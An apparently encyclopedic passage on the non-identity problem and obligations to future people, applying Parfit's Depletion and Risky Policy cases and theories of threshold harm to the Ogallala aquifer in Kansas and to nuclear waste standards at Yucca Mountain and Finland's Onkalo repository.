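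The Wide Principle has its own problems. It has to compare outcomes with different numbers of people, so Parfit gave it two parts. An outcome is better in one way if it benefits people more in total, and in another way if it benefits each person more. He compared a million people at level 1,000 with a hundred billion at level 1. The second group benefits about a hundred times as much in total, but each member benefits a thousandth as much, and Parfit judged the first outcome better.

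This *Wide Dual Principle* has no formula. Parfit admitted that it is harder to choose between a population at 100 and one twice as large at 75, and it is no easier to choose between three million people at 40 and one million at 90. One objection, made in the Stanford Encyclopedia, is that we cannot test such a theory until we know how to balance its parts. Masny (2019) argues in *On Parfit's Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle* that even the best version cannot avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, though it makes accepting that conclusion easier to justify.

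Another drawback is that people who already exist get no special weight when we compare outcomes. Suppose that in one outcome Jack lives to 70 and Jane to 80, while in the other Jack lives to 71 and Sally, who exists instead of Jane, lives to 60. Parfit thinks the outcome with Jane is better. He allows that if Jack is about to die at 70 and neither woman exists yet, we may have a duty to save him anyway, just as we may have a duty to save our own children rather than a larger number of strangers. But he warns that if every generation favours itself in this way, they "might together wreck the Earth".

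If existence can be a benefit, people may also have a reason to make sure there are future people. Feinberg thought that universal, voluntary childlessness would be a tragedy but would violate no one's rights. Parfit imagines everyone giving up having children in order to live for a thousand years, and thinks they would be acting wrongly. Anyone who agrees with Narveson that we should be neutral about making happy people will count this reason to create people against the Wide Principle.

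### Accepting that Depletion is not wrong

Some philosophers keep the person-affecting principle and accept its implications. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Heyd thinks it makes no sense to compare how well someone fares with how they would have fared if they had never existed. On his view, no act can harm a person by bringing them into existence, however terrible their life. He puts such acts in a separate category, which he calls "genethical", where they are neither morally permissible nor wrong.

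David Boonin limits the conclusion to lives worth living. According to Parfit, Boonin agrees that Depletion would make things go much worse and denies only that it would be wrong. One of his comparisons is to someone who could save a distant child's life by giving a fairly small sum to an aid agency. Most people think it would be better to give the money but not wrong to keep it.

Parfit replies that an act is wrong if it makes things go much worse and there is an alternative that is worse for no one, violates no one's rights and has no other moral flaw. This is a good objection to the general claim that an act cannot be wrong if it is worse for no one. But it does not settle the Depletion case, because conserving leaves each living person 3 points worse off. Boonin could say that the community need not accept that loss. Parfit would answer that how much we can be morally required to give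 up is a separate question.

Boonin also suggests why people still think Depletion is wrong. Normally, an act that causes people to do badly also makes them worse off, and he suggests that we have trouble remembering that this is not so in Depletion. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that philosophers who know the distinction well still think Depletion is wrong. Neither point is conclusive, since an intuition can survive even after someone understands why it might be mistaken.

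Boonin finds it harder to accept his conclusion about a risky energy policy that later kills tens of thousands of people, a case that bears on nuclear waste. *The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living* (2022) objects that Boonin's argument would also permit creating a person whose life is not worth living when one could have created a different person with a good life. If that is right, he cannot limit his conclusion to lives worth living, and fewer people will accept it.

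### Whether Ana and Ben are different people in the relevant sense

Wolf rejects the idea that our identities depend so precisely on our genes. If gene therapy changed the DNA in all of a patient's cells, he points out, the patient could not refuse to pay the hospital by claiming that a different person had ordered the treatment. Wolf thinks that the concept of identity is vague and that different versions of it suit different purposes. If a will leaves money to John and Mitzi's fourth child, their fourth child inherits it, whichever month the couple conceived.

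Wolf thinks we should identify who has a complaint about Depletion in a similarly broad way, as those whose interests our choices will affect. Described this way, the people of 2474 are the same population under either policy, and Depletion makes them worse off.

Wolf builds on Douglas MacLean's suggestion that an act wrongs a person who fits a certain description if another act would have made whoever fitted that description better off. This would let Ana say, "You ruined the soil for whoever farms this valley, and I farm it." Wolf quotes the philosopher Caspar Hare on why this matters. If the only objection to an act is that it made the world worse, everybody can make that objection and the act's apparent victim has no special grievance.

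Parfit had already rejected a similar view. He was the second of his mother's three children, and he wrote that if being the second child made him who he was, he would have been his own younger sister if his mother had not conceived a child when she conceived him. Wolf answers that nobody needs to claim that birth order defines a person for every purpose. Parfit's place in the family matters for some purposes, such as inheritance, but not for others.

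Not all of Wolf's analogies support him. He imagines that Gimel rolls boulders down a mountain for fun and crushes the foot of a hiker, Daleth. Gimel owed it to anyone who might be on the path below not to do this. But like Feinberg's distant figures, Daleth would have been unhurt if Gimel had done nothing, so the case doesn't show that Ana, who would not have existed under the other policy, has a complaint.

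Wolf also chooses his conception of identity because it fits the No-Difference View, on which it makes no moral difference whether the same people would have existed. Someone who doubts that view, as Boonin would, has no reason to accept the conception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an "explanatory gap" in proposals of this kind, because they leave unclear what the community did that was bad for Ana in particular. Wolf acknowledges a further problem when the two policies lead to different numbers of people. If three million people live under Depletion and only one million under Conservation, it is not clear whose places the extra two million fill. He believes there is a solution but does not give it.

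### People who would exist under either policy

The argument for Depletion relied on the assumption that the policy leaves nobody who ever lives worse off. Roberts (2019), in *Why Wear Blinders?*, notes that Boonin's conclusion covers only choices that do not harm still other people. So it matters whether some of the people of 2474 would have existed without Depletion.

Suppose that 100,000 of the million future people would exist under either policy. Each of them has 40 points under Depletion and would have had 90 under Conservation, a loss of 50 each and 5 million in total. People alive today gain only 3 million in total. If we simply add gains and losses, the harm outweighs the benefit once more than 60,000 people would exist either way. A right to fertile soil might count against Depletion even with far fewer victims.

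Filippo Magni has proposed deriving our duties to future people in general from our duties to those who will exist whatever we do. One of Gosseries's objections, in *On Partial Non-identity Cases, Teaching Frugality and Philosophy's Performativity* (2023), concerns how many such people there are. Magni thinks two policies will produce entirely different populations only in the very remote future, while Gosseries suspects the problem is wider and suggests that actuarial science might help settle the question. If Parfit's estimate of one or two centuries is right, hardly anyone alive when the damage begins in his Depletion case would exist under both policies.

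Gosseries also finds the proposal incomplete. He compares it to a society with two racial groups in which people derive their duties to one group from their duties to the other. People might treat both groups decently, but the explanation of their duties would be wrong, because each group should matter in its own right. The proposal also makes it hard to say how much we should leave for a large population if only some of its members count directly.

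Lukas Tank has suggested that this makes little practical difference, because counting people whose identities are not yet fixed would not greatly change our climate duties. Bontly's article in the Intergenerational Justice Review gives a reason to doubt that. Adapting to climate change can help people already alive, whereas cutting emissions mostly helps later generations. A government that counted only people whose identities are fixed might therefore spend more on adaptation and less on cutting emissions.

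Melinda Roberts argues that even Ana might have existed under Conservation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, her chance of existing was tiny under either policy before the community chose. If that chance was one in a billion under both, her prospects were better under Conservation, because if she existed she would have 90 points under Conservation and 40 under Depletion.

Harney objects that comparing Ana's two lives requires her to exist under both policies, and that the chance of this would be the product of two small chances, or one in a billion billion. Roberts's argument may still give the community a reason to conserve, since every possible person has better prospects under that policy. But Ana, once born, would almost certainly not have existed if the community had conserved.

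Gosseries thinks we don't need to find somebody whom Depletion harms. He separates injustice from harm, which he calls the *severance strategy*, and looks at how a policy distributes advantages between generations. A choice could then be unjust even if it left nobody worse off than they would otherwise have been.

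## A shrinking aquifer: a minimum that everyone needs

Unlike Gosseries, some philosophers still look for someone harmed by Depletion. They appeal to threshold harm, which means being caused to live below a fixed minimum. Water is a good test of this idea because everyone needs some, and hydrologists can estimate how much will be left in the ground long before anyone knows who will drink it.

The High Plains aquifer is a layer of water-bearing sand and gravel beneath parts of eight American states, from South Dakota to Texas. Much of it, including the part under western Kansas, is also called the Ogallala aquifer. Farmers there irrigate corn and wheat in a dry climate, and irrigation accounts for about 95% of the water pumped.

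### How much water is left

The High Plains Aquifer held about 2.91 billion acre-feet of recoverable water in 2019, according to the US Geological Survey's *Water-Level and Recoverable Water in Storage Changes, High Plains Aquifer*. An acre-foot is about 1.2 million litres, enough to cover an acre one foot deep. The total had fallen by 286 million acre-feet, or about 9%, since large-scale irrigation began around 1950.

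Some places have lost far more than 9%. The figures below are for the three groundwater management districts in western Kansas. The yearly declines come from the Kansas Geological Survey's *Groundwater levels in the Kansas High Plains aquifer see first overall increase* (April 2026), and the rest come from Whittemore, Butler and Wilson's *2023 Status of the High Plains Aquifer in Kansas* (2023).

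| | Northwest | West-central | Southwest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the water table since large-scale irrigation began | 28 feet | 51 feet | 101 feet |
| Share of the aquifer's thickness lost | 25% | 61% | 45% |
| Average thickness left | 75 feet | 32 feet | 142 feet |
| Average fall per year, 1996–2025 | 0.49 feet | 0.53 feet | 1.66 feet |
| Cut in pumping that would hold levels steady for now | 18% | 32% | 25% |

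The southwest has the most water left but is losing it fastest. At 1.66 feet a year, its 142 feet would last about 85 years, although many wells would fail much sooner. That is an average, and *Kansas farmers brace for water cuts to save Ogallala Aquifer* (Sunflower State Radio, 2024) reported that the aquifer was all but gone in some parts of the district, while others had more than 60 years left even if nobody cut back.

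Farmers pump much more water from the aquifer than rain replaces. *The High Plains Aquifer* (Buchanan, Wilson and Butler, revised 2023) puts natural recharge in the Ogallala part of Kansas at about 0.75 million acre-feet a year, against pumping of about 2.3 million. Whittemore and colleagues still think that pumping cuts of 18% to 32% would stop the decline for up to a few decades, because water also reaches the aquifer in other ways, such as from sediment that keeps draining for years after the water table falls. That inflow will eventually shrink if people pump less, so they will probably have to cut further. Heavy rain in 2025 raised levels across the Kansas part of the aquifer by an average of 0.2 feet, the first rise since 2019, but levels in the southwest still fell by 0.62 feet.

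Estimates of the aquifer's remaining life depend on what people want the water for. The Kansas Geological Survey counts an area as usable while a well there can pump at least 200 gallons a minute throughout the growing season, the rate irrigation needs. A good household well produces 5 to 10. Buchanan and colleagues therefore expect the most depleted areas to be effectively exhausted within a decade or two unless farmers pump less, but expect most household wells to keep working far into the future. They think most towns should have enough water too, with proper planning.

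### What Kansas now requires

In December 2022 the Kansas Water Authority voted to declare that a policy of "planned depletion" was no longer in the state's best interest. The next year, the Legislature required each district to identify its "priority areas of concern", including areas with an estimated 50 years or less of usable groundwater. Districts had to submit action plans by 1 July 2026, and the state's chief engineer had 90 days to review each one.

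The chief engineer, Earl Lewis, rejected the southwestern district's plan. According to KSAL's *Groundwater Use Control Area Established in SW Kansas* (2026), the state concluded that the plan did not reasonably address the decline. On 20 November 2026 Lewis issued his own plan, which sets a limit for each non-domestic water right in the area for the five years from January 2028 (Fortozo, *Action plan issued for southwest Kansas groundwater level declines*, 2026). Lewis warned that total depletion could take hundreds or thousands of years to reverse.

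Large cuts in water use are possible. In 2013, farmers in a 99-square-mile area of northwest Kansas agreed to use 20% less water. Over the next nine years they used about 30% less, after allowing for the weather, and the water table fell about 58% more slowly. Preliminary studies found no effect on their incomes.

The new limits apply to people who are pumping now. If the state had let them pump freely and somebody in 2176 did not have enough water as a result, would that person have been wronged?

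### Harm measured from a minimum

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Meyer defines threshold harm by three conditions. An act harms a person only if:

1. The act causes or allows that person to be below the threshold. This includes causing someone to come into existence below it.
2. The person would not be in that state if the agent had not acted with respect to them at all.
3. If the agent could not avoid causing harm of this kind, the agent failed to keep it as small as possible.

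None of these conditions requires the person to be worse off than they would otherwise have been. Someone who had never existed would not have been short of water, so the second condition can be met even when the act determined who would live. Meyer holds that the victim is worse off than she *ought* to be, and that once she exists, we owe it to her that she is not in this state. On his account, the duty is therefore directed, even though nobody can identify her when it has to be carried out.

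Meyer's definition does not set the threshold, but related accounts suggest which conditions should count as harmed states. Elizabeth Harman points to pain, illness, injury and early death, which are bad compared with a healthy life and not only compared with what would otherwise have happened. For Seana Shiffrin, harm is roughly a condition that cuts someone off from the life they want to lead. In her example, a rich man has no other way to share his wealth with some islanders, so he drops cubes of gold on them from a plane, and one cube breaks a man's arm. The gold leaves the injured man better off overall, but Shiffrin holds that the rich man has still harmed him and owes him an apology. She thinks that we may harm someone without their consent to save them from a greater harm, but not merely to give them a benefit.

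Herstein suggests that future people may have "threshold interests" in the events that determine who they are. If they do, these interests could support rights under the interest theory even without counterfactual harm.

### Three plans for one county

In 1996 the water scientist Peter Gleick proposed a minimum of 50 litres per person per day: 5 for drinking, 20 for sanitation, 15 for bathing and 10 for preparing food. The World Health Organization usually gives a range of 50 to 100 litres.

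Imagine a county above the aquifer that must choose between three pumping plans. Whichever it chooses, 10,000 people will live there in 2176, half in the west, where the aquifer is thick, and half in the east, where it is thin. As in the Depletion case, different people will be born under each plan. The invented figures show how many litres of water each person will have at home each day.

| Plan | West | East | People below 50 litres |
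|---|---|---|---|
| Pump freely | 40 | 20 | 10,000 |
| Pump less | 300 | 60 | 0 |
| Pump less and share through a pipeline | 190 | 170 | 0 |

Suppose the county pumps freely and Rosa lives in the east in 2176. She has 20 litres a day, which is below the threshold. She would not be in that state if the county had pumped less, because she would not exist. Either of the other plans would have kept everyone above 50 litres, so the county could have avoided the harm. The case meets all three of Meyer's conditions.

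Unlike Parfit's principle Q, this test applies even when the number of people differs between plans. If 30,000 people lived in the county after free pumping and 10,000 otherwise, each of the 30,000 who was short of water would still have a complaint. Ana, who often goes short of food on the exhausted soil, would also have a complaint, but people in Lesser Depletion, who have enough, would not.

Meeting the three conditions is not enough to show that someone has been harmed, because Meyer offers them only as necessary conditions. Suppose a bus company changes its timetable, two strangers meet on the bus, and their child grows up in a village that has never had enough water. The company helped bring about the existence of someone below the threshold, the child would not be in that state otherwise, and the company could have kept the old timetable. But surely it did not harm the child. A full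 account would presumably require the act to help explain why the person is short of something, as well as why the person exists. Free pumping meets this requirement, unlike the timetable change.

A sceptic may also say that the argument is circular, because claiming that Rosa is harmed by being worse off than she ought to be already assumes that someone owed her 50 litres. The best reply is that the threshold rests on facts about what happens to people without enough water. Someone who cannot wash or keep a toilet clean is more likely to fall ill, whoever they are and however they came to exist. That explains why Rosa's condition is bad for her, but it takes a further argument to show that the county had a duty to prevent it.

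### Whether Rosa would give up her right

Rosa is glad to be alive. If someone told her she would never have existed had the county pumped less, she might say she prefers life with 20 litres a day to no life at all. Some philosophers, including John Harris, conclude that a person in this position would waive any right to the minimum. The county would then have harmed her without wronging her. Parfit suspected much the same about people who live after Greater Depletion.

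But being glad about an outcome is different from waiving a right. James Woodward imagines an airline that refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes, killing everyone on board. The man is glad he was not on it, but the airline still wronged him. The example shows that a person can benefit from a wrong and still have a complaint about it, but not that Rosa has one, since the man would have existed whether or not the airline had sold him the ticket.

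Meyer argues that Rosa can have a legitimate complaint even though she does not wish the county had acted differently. By complaining, she may want to get an acknowledgement or a pipeline paid for by the county, and neither requires her to regret having been born.

The waiver is also imaginary, since nobody had given up anything when the county chose its plan. We sometimes act on consent we only expect to receive, as when surgeons operate on an unconscious patient, but they do this to save the patient from something worse. Free pumping does not save Rosa from anything, because before she existed there was nobody to be in danger.

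Even if Rosa would waive her right, she can't waive the rights of the other 9,999 residents. Some of them may be less glad to be alive, and some will be babies, who can't waive anything but still have rights on the interest theory. A defender of the waiver objection could appeal instead to what each resident would reasonably choose, but then the objection no longer depends on anyone actually waiving a right.

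David Heyd doubts that someone can have a complaint about a condition she could not have existed without. This objection is harder to answer, because no choice the county could have made before Rosa was conceived would have given her more water. Any such choice, including saving money for a future pipeline, might have led to different people being born. Once Rosa exists, people can build the pipeline for her. That could satisfy her claim, but her contemporaries are best placed to do it. To hold the county responsible for its earlier choice, Meyer has to say that we can wrong someone by making it foreseeable that her claim will go unmet.

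Applying the same minimum to parents raises a further problem. Suppose Rosa's parents knew how little water she would have. They could have avoided this by not having a child, so on Meyer's conditions they may have harmed her too. Many people today have less than 50 litres a day, and it would be absurd to tell them they wrong their children by having them.

Some philosophers therefore use a much lower threshold for the decision to create a person, under which the child has a complaint only if their development or lifespan is drastically reduced. But if that threshold also applied to the county, people who managed to grow old on 20 litres might have no complaint. Anyone who wants to keep 50 litres for the county needs to explain why the two decisions differ. One explanation is that the parents did not cause the shortage and had a strong interest in having a family, whereas the county caused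 the shortage and could have provided everyone with enough.

### Enough for each, and what happens above it

Threshold harm fits well with *sufficientarianism*, the view that justice requires that each person have enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, one plausible version holds that we have weighty reasons to make sure people have enough, and that once they do, our reasons to benefit them further change in weight. Strong sufficientarians give absolute priority to people below the minimum, while weak sufficientarians give them some priority, which leaves room for other considerations.

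An advantage of this view is that it limits what present people have to give up. They do not have to make themselves poor for the sake of trivial improvements to later people's lives. They might have to if we were instead required to benefit later people whenever the total benefit was large enough, with extra weight for people who were worse off. There may be so many later people that giving each one more litre a day would justify great sacrifices now, even if those people already had plenty.

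However, the minimum does not help the county choose between its other two plans. If it pumps less without building a pipeline, people in the west have 300 litres and people in the east have 60. With the pipeline, the figures are 190 and 170. Nobody is below 50 under either plan, so neither causes threshold harm, although many people would think the pipeline fairer. A plan that gave everyone 60 litres when another would have given everyone 300 would not cause threshold harm either.

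Gosseries sees this as a reason to reject threshold harm as a general basis for justice between generations. As Unruh (2024) explains in *On Axel Gosseries's What Is Intergenerational Justice?*, Gosseries argues that threshold harm is incompatible with most theories of distributive justice. For example, someone who thinks a just policy makes the worst-off people as well off as possible will object to leaving the east with 60 litres when it could have had 170, but cannot explain the objection by saying that the plan harms anyone.

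Unruh replies that if being below the threshold is a harm, being above it is a benefit, and that an unequal distribution of benefits can be unjust. Without the pipeline, each person in the west has a benefit of 250 litres and each person in the east has a benefit of 10 litres. With the pipeline, the benefits are 140 and 120 litres. An egalitarian can therefore object to the unequal plan without claiming that it harms the people in the east.

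This makes the two ideas compatible, but the threshold explains very little of the injustice. The difference between west and east is 240 litres whether we measure from 50 litres or from zero, and a separate principle about equality makes that difference unjust. Ratios do depend on the threshold. People in the west have 5 times as much water as people in the east, but 25 times as much benefit measured from 50 litres, and only 7 times as much measured from 20. So an egalitarian who cares about ratios would have to defend the exact position of the threshold, which critics find the most arbitrary part of the theory.

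Unruh says that her proposal only loosens the connection between justice and harm. It allows an unfair distribution of benefits to be an injustice even if no one has been harmed. Her view is therefore closer to Gosseries's severance strategy than it may first appear.

### Who sets the minimum

Richard Arneson and others object that any particular threshold must be arbitrary. Someone with 49 litres a day is hardly worse off than someone with 51, so it seems strange that only the first should have a claim of justice. Defenders can reply that many sensible rules, such as speed limits, draw lines through gradual changes. They can also give the line less importance, as weak sufficientarians do, so that the needs of someone with 49 litres are only slightly more urgent than those of someone with 51.

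A minimum based on what people need works better than one based on what other people have. If the threshold were the average supply in 2176, leaving everyone in the county with 20 litres would harm nobody, because nobody would have less than the average. If it were the average supply today, later people would be entitled to as much as we use, even if we use far more than anyone needs.

The harder question is which needs the minimum should include. Ishman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Groundwater Science in Action*, estimate that irrigation in Kansas used about 2.7 million acre-feet of the aquifer's water a year between 2015 and 2024. That would supply about 180 million people with 50 litres a day each, and Kansas has about three million people. Even the natural recharge of the Ogallala part of the state would be enough for about 50 million. A minimum that covered only household use would therefore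 hardly restrict irrigation in most of the region. It would matter mainly where the aquifer is very thin or the water is unsafe, as near Garden City, where uranium in the groundwater has reached levels of concern.

Lewis warned of a broader harm, the economic devastation of communities that depend on irrigation. If people also need a way to earn a living and a town that can afford a school and a hospital, the minimum will protect far more of the aquifer. But it will also be harder to predict what later people need the water for, because although they will have a basic need for an income whoever they are, they might earn it without irrigated corn.

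Living people decide how much water to leave. Water users in Kansas elect the boards that run the groundwater districts, so the people with the most to lose from a high minimum have a large say in setting it. The column *For decades, Kansas ignored the water crisis out west* (2026), published by the Kansas Press Association, describes local officials in the southwest as fiercely resisting the state's plan. Moore (2026) reports in *Groups are upset about plans to save water in western Kansas* that other critics think the conservation plans do too little. Existing rules also do little for future people. Under the state's doctrine of "first in time, first in right", older water rights take priority when water is short, so anyone who applies for a new right in 2176 would rank behind everyone with an older one.

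Although living people set the minimum, this does not show that it is whatever they decide, since doctors and boards can be wrong about how much water people need. But a minimum based on health is easier to check than one based on how large a farming economy the board wants to preserve.

### When no plan can reach the minimum

Parts of the aquifer are already nearly dry, so in some places there may be no plan that provides enough for everyone. Under Meyer's third condition, if the county cannot avoid leaving people below the threshold, it harms them only if it fails to keep the harm as small as possible. Rosa might then have 20 litres a day without the present county having harmed her. She may still have a complaint against earlier people who used up the water when they had a choice. Likewise, officials who wait until only bad options remain are still responsible, because they could have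 acted sooner.

Keeping the harm as small as possible can mean different things. Suppose 600 people have 45 litres a day and 400 have 15, and the county can afford only one of two projects. One would give each of the 600 another 5 litres, bringing them up to the minimum. The other would give each of the 400 another 5 litres, leaving them with 20.

If the aim is to get as many people as possible up to the minimum, the county should help the 600. It should also help them if the aim is to reduce the total shortfall, because that project provides 3,000 litres a day and the other only 2,000. Under both principles, the county would leave the worst-off people with 15 litres to help people who are much closer to having enough. Meyer therefore prefers to give more weight to benefits for people further below the minimum. If a litre counts twice as much for someone who has less than 25, helping the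 400 is worth 4,000 and helping the 600 is worth 3,000. If the better-off group were large enough, the county should still help them instead, so this principle makes sacrificing the worst off less likely but does not rule it out.

The county could also meet the minimum by pumping freely until nobody lives there. If everyone had moved away by 2176, nobody in the county would have less than 50 litres. Those who had to leave might have a complaint about losing their homes, and a minimum that included a habitable place would cover it. But people born elsewhere to families who had left long ago, and who had enough of everything, would have no complaint based on threshold harm, even if the county could have remained a good place to live.

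## Nuclear waste: protecting whoever will live near the repository

Parfit's Risky Policy case is about how buried nuclear waste could poison people in the distant future. A community must choose between two energy policies, both completely safe for at least three centuries. One would raise living standards somewhat over the next century, but it involves burying nuclear waste where there may be earthquakes in the distant future. The community chooses this policy. Many centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation that gives thousands of people an incurable disease. They have no symptoms until it kills them at about the age of 40. Parfit assumes that their lives are worth living and that the radiation affects only people born after its release.

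As in the Depletion case, the choice changes who is born, so the victims would never have existed under the safe policy. Hoffmann (2019), in *Climate change, non-identity and moral ontology*, quotes Parfit as being "tempted to suppress the argument" because people might conclude from it that they could be less concerned about the remote effects of their policies.

The community in Risky Policy only creates a risk, unlike the people who deplete a resource. The people it endangers are also easy to describe, as whoever will live near the waste. Governments that bury real waste have to protect people identified in this way.

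### The limits for Yucca Mountain

In 1987 the US Congress told the Department of Energy to study just one site for the country's spent nuclear fuel, Yucca Mountain in the Nevada desert. The department planned to put up to 70,000 metric tons of waste in tunnels about 1,000 feet underground. Metal containers and dry rock would keep water away from the waste at first, but the containers would probably fail after thousands of years. Radioactive material could then seep into the groundwater, which flows south towards the farming community of Amargosa Valley. One of the radioactive materials, neptunium-237, takes more than two million years to lose half its radioactivity.

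The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set the safety standard in 2001. For 10,000 years, nobody near the site was to receive more than 15 millirems of radiation a year from the repository. For later periods, the Department of Energy only had to calculate the doses and publish them.

Congress had required the EPA to follow the findings of the National Academy of Sciences, which had seen no scientific basis for limiting the safety standard to 10,000 years. The Academy thought the greatest danger might come after tens or hundreds of thousands of years, and that the site's geology was predictable for about a million. In *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the 10,000-year period because the EPA had rejected this advice. The judges relied on the wording of the statute and did not discuss what we owe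 to people that far in the future.

The EPA replaced the standard in *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008). The new limits are:

| Time after disposal | Highest dose from the repository per year |
|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 years | 15 millirems |
| From 10,000 to 1 million years | 100 millirems |

For comparison, people outdoors in Amargosa Valley receive about 110 millirems a year from space and from the ground.

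The later limit is nearly seven times as high as the earlier one. The EPA's main defence was that forecasts become much less reliable over such long periods. It modelled an imaginary repository that leaked just enough to reach the first limit after 10,000 years. By the time the dose peaked, the range of estimates was about a hundred times as wide as it had been at 10,000 years. The EPA also pointed out that international experts recommend a yearly limit of 100 millirems for members of the public today.

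Uncertainty about how much radiation will escape is a weak reason to allow more of it, since a cautious regulator might respond to a wider range of estimates by demanding a lower average. The comparison with today's public limit is a better reason, because distant people would get a level of safety that we accept for ourselves. But this one repository has to meet a stricter limit for people in the first 10,000 years than for the people after them.

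The EPA wrote that it did not question whether there is an obligation to future generations, but it found no consensus on what kind of obligation this is, how long it lasts or whether it changes over time. It could therefore set limits for a million years without deciding whether anyone has a right to them.

### The invented person

To check a design against these limits, the Department of Energy has to calculate somebody's dose. The EPA invented a person for this purpose and called them the "reasonably maximally exposed individual". According to the eCFR's *Public Health and Environmental Standards for Disposal*, which gives the rules in force in August 2026, this person:

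- lives above the most contaminated groundwater outside a controlled area around the repository;
- drinks two litres of water a day from wells there;
- has the average diet and way of life of people who now live in Amargosa Valley.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides on the licence. Its *Required characteristics of the reasonably maximally exposed individual* adds that the person is an adult whose body works as adults' bodies do today, and that the radioactivity in the well water is averaged over 3,000 acre-feet, the amount people are assumed to pump each year.

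The EPA's 2001 rule placed this person about 18 kilometres south of the repository. Water closer to the mountain might be more contaminated, but it is also much deeper. The EPA reasoned that people living there would pump enough to drink but not to farm, while someone 18 kilometres away might also eat contaminated home-grown food and so receive a higher total dose.

The department must allow for changes in geology, groundwater and climate, but it must assume that society, technology and human biology stay as they are. Nobody expects Amargosa Valley to be the same in 100,000 years. The Academy thought scientists could predict how the rock would behave for about a million years, but could predict how people would live for a few hundred years at most.

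The need for water is the safest prediction in this description. Anyone who lives in the valley will have to drink, even if they import all their food or have customs we cannot imagine. The same need could lead them to the waste. The rules require the department to consider what would happen if people drilling for water went through a corroded container without noticing.

The planners in Parfit's story would also have had to consider the earthquake, unless it was extremely unlikely. The department may ignore only events with less than one chance in 100 million of happening in a given year. An event at that cut-off would have about a 1% chance of happening over a million years.

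Because the invented person cannot sue, the challenge to the 2001 rule depended on living people such as Ed Goedhart, an Amargosa Valley resident who belonged to two of the groups that brought it. The government questioned whether the groups had standing, meaning a sufficient injury of their own to bring the case. The court accepted that radioactive material might not reach Goedhart's community for thousands of years, but held that living next to land where the government planned to bury 70,000 metric tons of waste was harm enough. A living resident could therefore enforce limits that would mostly protect people born long after he died. The ruling does not show that the government owed those limits to the later residents, only that a court could apply the limits before those residents existed.

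### Finland's repository

The United States still has no permanent place for about 95,000 metric tons of spent fuel, according to Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026). On 22 October 2026, Finland's government gave the waste company Posiva a licence to operate Onkalo, a repository on the island of Olkiluoto. Posiva plans to seal about 6,500 tonnes of uranium in some 3,300 copper canisters and bury them about 430 metres down in bedrock that is 1.9 billion years old. The aim is to isolate the waste for at least 100,000 years.

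Joule Post expects Posiva to start burying spent fuel in the first half of 2027. But EconoTimes' *Finland Grants First Operating License for Permanent Spent-Fuel Site* (2026) reports that the site has no opening date yet, because the safety regulator must first approve the results of commissioning tests.

The regulator had already concluded in August that the facility met its requirements, including those for long-term geological safety. Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026) reports that the regulator proposed two conditions, that Posiva carry out its first periodic safety assessment within 10 years and that it update its long-term safety case once the disposal system is running. The licence lasts until the end of 2070. Finnish law bans importing nuclear waste for disposal, which limits the risk near Olkiluoto to that from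 waste produced by the country's own reactors.

These rules let regulators correct their forecasts while Posiva is still working on the site. Once Posiva has sealed the tunnels, people living nearby will depend on copper, clay and rock for protection. This is partly deliberate. In defending its 2008 standards, the EPA cited an international committee's argument that we should not presume future societies will be stable, and that they might neglect waste stores that need guarding. People will need working institutions, but a repository is safer if it doesn't depend on them.

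### Claims that belong to a position

The law often protects anyone who is in a particular position. A landlord, for example, has to make a flat safe for whoever rents it. If the landlord removes the smoke alarm in March and Marek becomes the tenant in June, Marek can complain about the missing alarm without having to show that the landlord had him in mind.

Philosophers have proposed that future people have role-based claims of the same kind, for example as "the person who will drink from this well". Suppose the US government approves a cheap and leaky repository. Five thousand years later, Nadia lives in Amargosa Valley, gets 3,000 millirems a year from her well (200 times the limit), and dies of cancer at 40. She fills the position that the invented person stands for. On this view, the government owed safe water to whoever would drink from the well, who turned out to be Nadia.

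The claim should belong to anyone who lives near the repository and depends on its groundwater, not just to people who fit the regulators' exact description of the invented person, which is a tool for testing designs. A child in the valley does not fit it, because the invented person is an adult, and neither does someone who drinks three litres a day. Presumably both have as much of a claim as Nadia.

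Our ignorance of who will live in the valley is not a problem for a role-based claim. It is much harder to say whether it is a problem that the choice of repository affects who will exist. Marek would have existed even if the landlord had kept the alarm, but Nadia would never have been born if the government had chosen a safer repository.

### Caring how people live, whoever they are

"The people of 2474" can mean particular people or whoever lives then, and "my future child" is ambiguous in the same way when a woman who is not yet pregnant cares about that child. Caspar Hare calls her concern *de re* if she means the particular child she will in fact have, and *de dicto* if she means whoever turns out to be her child. If she waits two months to conceive and has a healthier baby, she has done something good for her future child *de dicto*, though the baby is not the one she would have had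 without waiting.

A government can likewise care about the people of Amargosa Valley, whoever they turn out to be, and it would show too little concern for them by building a leaky repository. But it does not follow that the government wronged Nadia. According to *Navigating Nonidentity* (Martin 2024), Hare thinks we can have obligations to people under a description without assuming that we wrong the particular person who later fits it.

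Jeffrey Reiman argues that it should not matter which particular person fits the description. He builds on the American philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own sex, race, talents or even generation. Reiman thinks these people would care about how they will live but not about which particular person they will be. Any of them might turn out to be the person at the well, so they would insist on clean water for whoever that is.

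Hoffmann thinks this approach has an advantage over Parfit's attempts to compare whole populations. It is based on what each person is entitled to, so it does not require adding up everyone's well-being, the step that leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. It also leads to a different judgment of the 14-year-old girl who has a child instead of waiting. On Hoffmann's view, she wrongs her son by failing to respect his right to normal functioning.

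However, this use of the veil assumes that everyone behind it will exist whatever they choose. Someone who asks "What if I am the person at the well?" imagines drinking dirty water under one policy and clean water under the other, but nobody at the well would exist under both. Reiman can reply that our particular identity is as irrelevant to justice as our race, so the veil ought to hide it. But people have the same race whichever principles they choose, so hiding it only stops them favouring themselves. Hiding the fact that some of them will exist only under the leaky policy leaves out something their choice determines, and whether justice should ignore that fact is the point in dispute.

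### Kumar's argument

Rahul Kumar gives the fullest defence of role-based claims, using the *contractualism* of the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Scanlon holds that we owe it to other people to act in ways we can justify to them. On his view, an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it.

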